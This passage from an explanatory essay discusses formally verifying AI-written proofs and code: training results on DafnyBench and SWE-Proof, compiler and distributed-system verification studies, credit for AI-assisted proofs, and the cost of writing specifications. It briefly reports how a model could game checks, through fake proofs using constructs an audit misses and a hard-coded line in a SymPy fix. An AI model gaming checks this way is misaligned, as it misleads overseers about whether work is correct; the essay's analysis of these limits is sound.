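The researchers tested the largest model, which has 35 billion parameters, on problems it hadn't trained on. It solved 66.1% of the DafnyBench problems before training and 93.5% afterwards. On SWE-Proof it solved 56.3% before training and all of them afterwards. Training with a pass-or-fail reward reached only 71.0% on DafnyBench. When every attempt at a problem fails, that reward gives them all the same score, so GRPO has no differences to learn from, while partial credit still shows which attempt came closest.

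These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers reported the version of the model from each training run that scored best on the same problems. The audit compares the specification with the original exactly, but it can find hidden assumptions only if it recognises the constructs that allow them. A fake proof that uses a construct the audit doesn't recognise would count towards the success rate.

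In a further experiment, the model had to repair the actual software as well as prove its small program correct. After training, it produced a complete proof for 88.1% of the problems, but only 72.5% of its repairs passed the project's hidden tests. The proof covered only the small program, which represents the software, so it can't guarantee that the software itself works. Some of the failures may be correct repairs rejected by faulty tests, since OpenAI found such tests in SWE-bench Verified.

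### Where verified software still failed

Earlier research on verified software found much the same division. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested had at some point produced wrong code without warning.

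One of the compilers Csmith tested was CompCert, whose developers had proved that most of its stages preserve a program's meaning. Csmith found early errors in parts that the proof didn't cover. After the developers fixed them, about six years of computing time spent testing the development version found no case where it generated wrong code. Csmith found bugs in the middle stages of the other compilers but none in CompCert's, which the proof covered.

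*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three systems that run across several computers and found 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers or return wrong results. Eleven were in the code connecting the verified part to the operating system and network, three were in specifications, and two were in verification tools. None were in the protocols that the developers had proved correct.

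Both studies support the optimistic view for the parts of a system that a proof covers. The remaining faults were concentrated in the assumptions and connections around the verified part, so developers can focus ordinary tests there.

### Credit and understanding

A correct proof can still be poor scholarship. Its author might rely on earlier work without crediting it, and more proof checking wouldn't expose this, because a formal proof records which theorems it uses but not where its author found the idea for combining them. Somebody who knows the earlier work has to read the paper to check whether it gives credit.

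Authors may also publish correct results that nobody fully understands yet. According to Torres, the mathematician Terence Tao ranked the Riemann proof as the least "digested" of three AI-assisted results announced on 20 November, because it existed only in Lean. Alpöge said written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, which few people could have read anyway.

Journals and conferences could ask authors to explain their results, but an author could rehearse an explanation written by AI. Live questions from an expert would probably test understanding better, but would take far more of reviewers' time.

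### How much ordinary work can people specify?

Wang and Huang treat full coverage as an exception, which seems right for most work. But the exception extends beyond mathematics to compilers, encryption and data structures, which often have precise requirements. When a developer moves a program to another language, the old program can serve as the specification, as con-leche did for con-ron.

A specification can cover some side effects too. In the database example, a proof could establish that the agent's program changes the chosen record and leaves the other 9,999 unchanged. The proof would hold for every possible database, without querying any of them. But it would cover emails or files only if the specification included them.

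The SymPy bug would also suit this method. A specification could require the function to return a correct solution whenever one exists, which would rule out both the original bug and the hard-coded line. It would still allow slow code unless it also limited the number of steps.

Writing all this down is often more work than the task itself. The median specification in SWE-Proof is 117 lines long, while the human fixes in METR's later study of SWE-bench Verified averaged about 17 changed lines. Reviewing such a small fix directly may be easier than reviewing its specification. The opposite was true of the Riemann hypothesis, which had a one-line statement, a well-tested library of definitions and 17 million lines of proof.

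AI models can write specifications, which should make them easier to produce. Someone still has to check that they match what the user wants, and Ma and colleagues cite studies in which models wrote specifications that were too weak. For Anna's question about selling her condo, a program could prove that each date satisfies the residence rule. It could also calculate when she would stop qualifying, but only if someone had thought to include that deadline in the specification.
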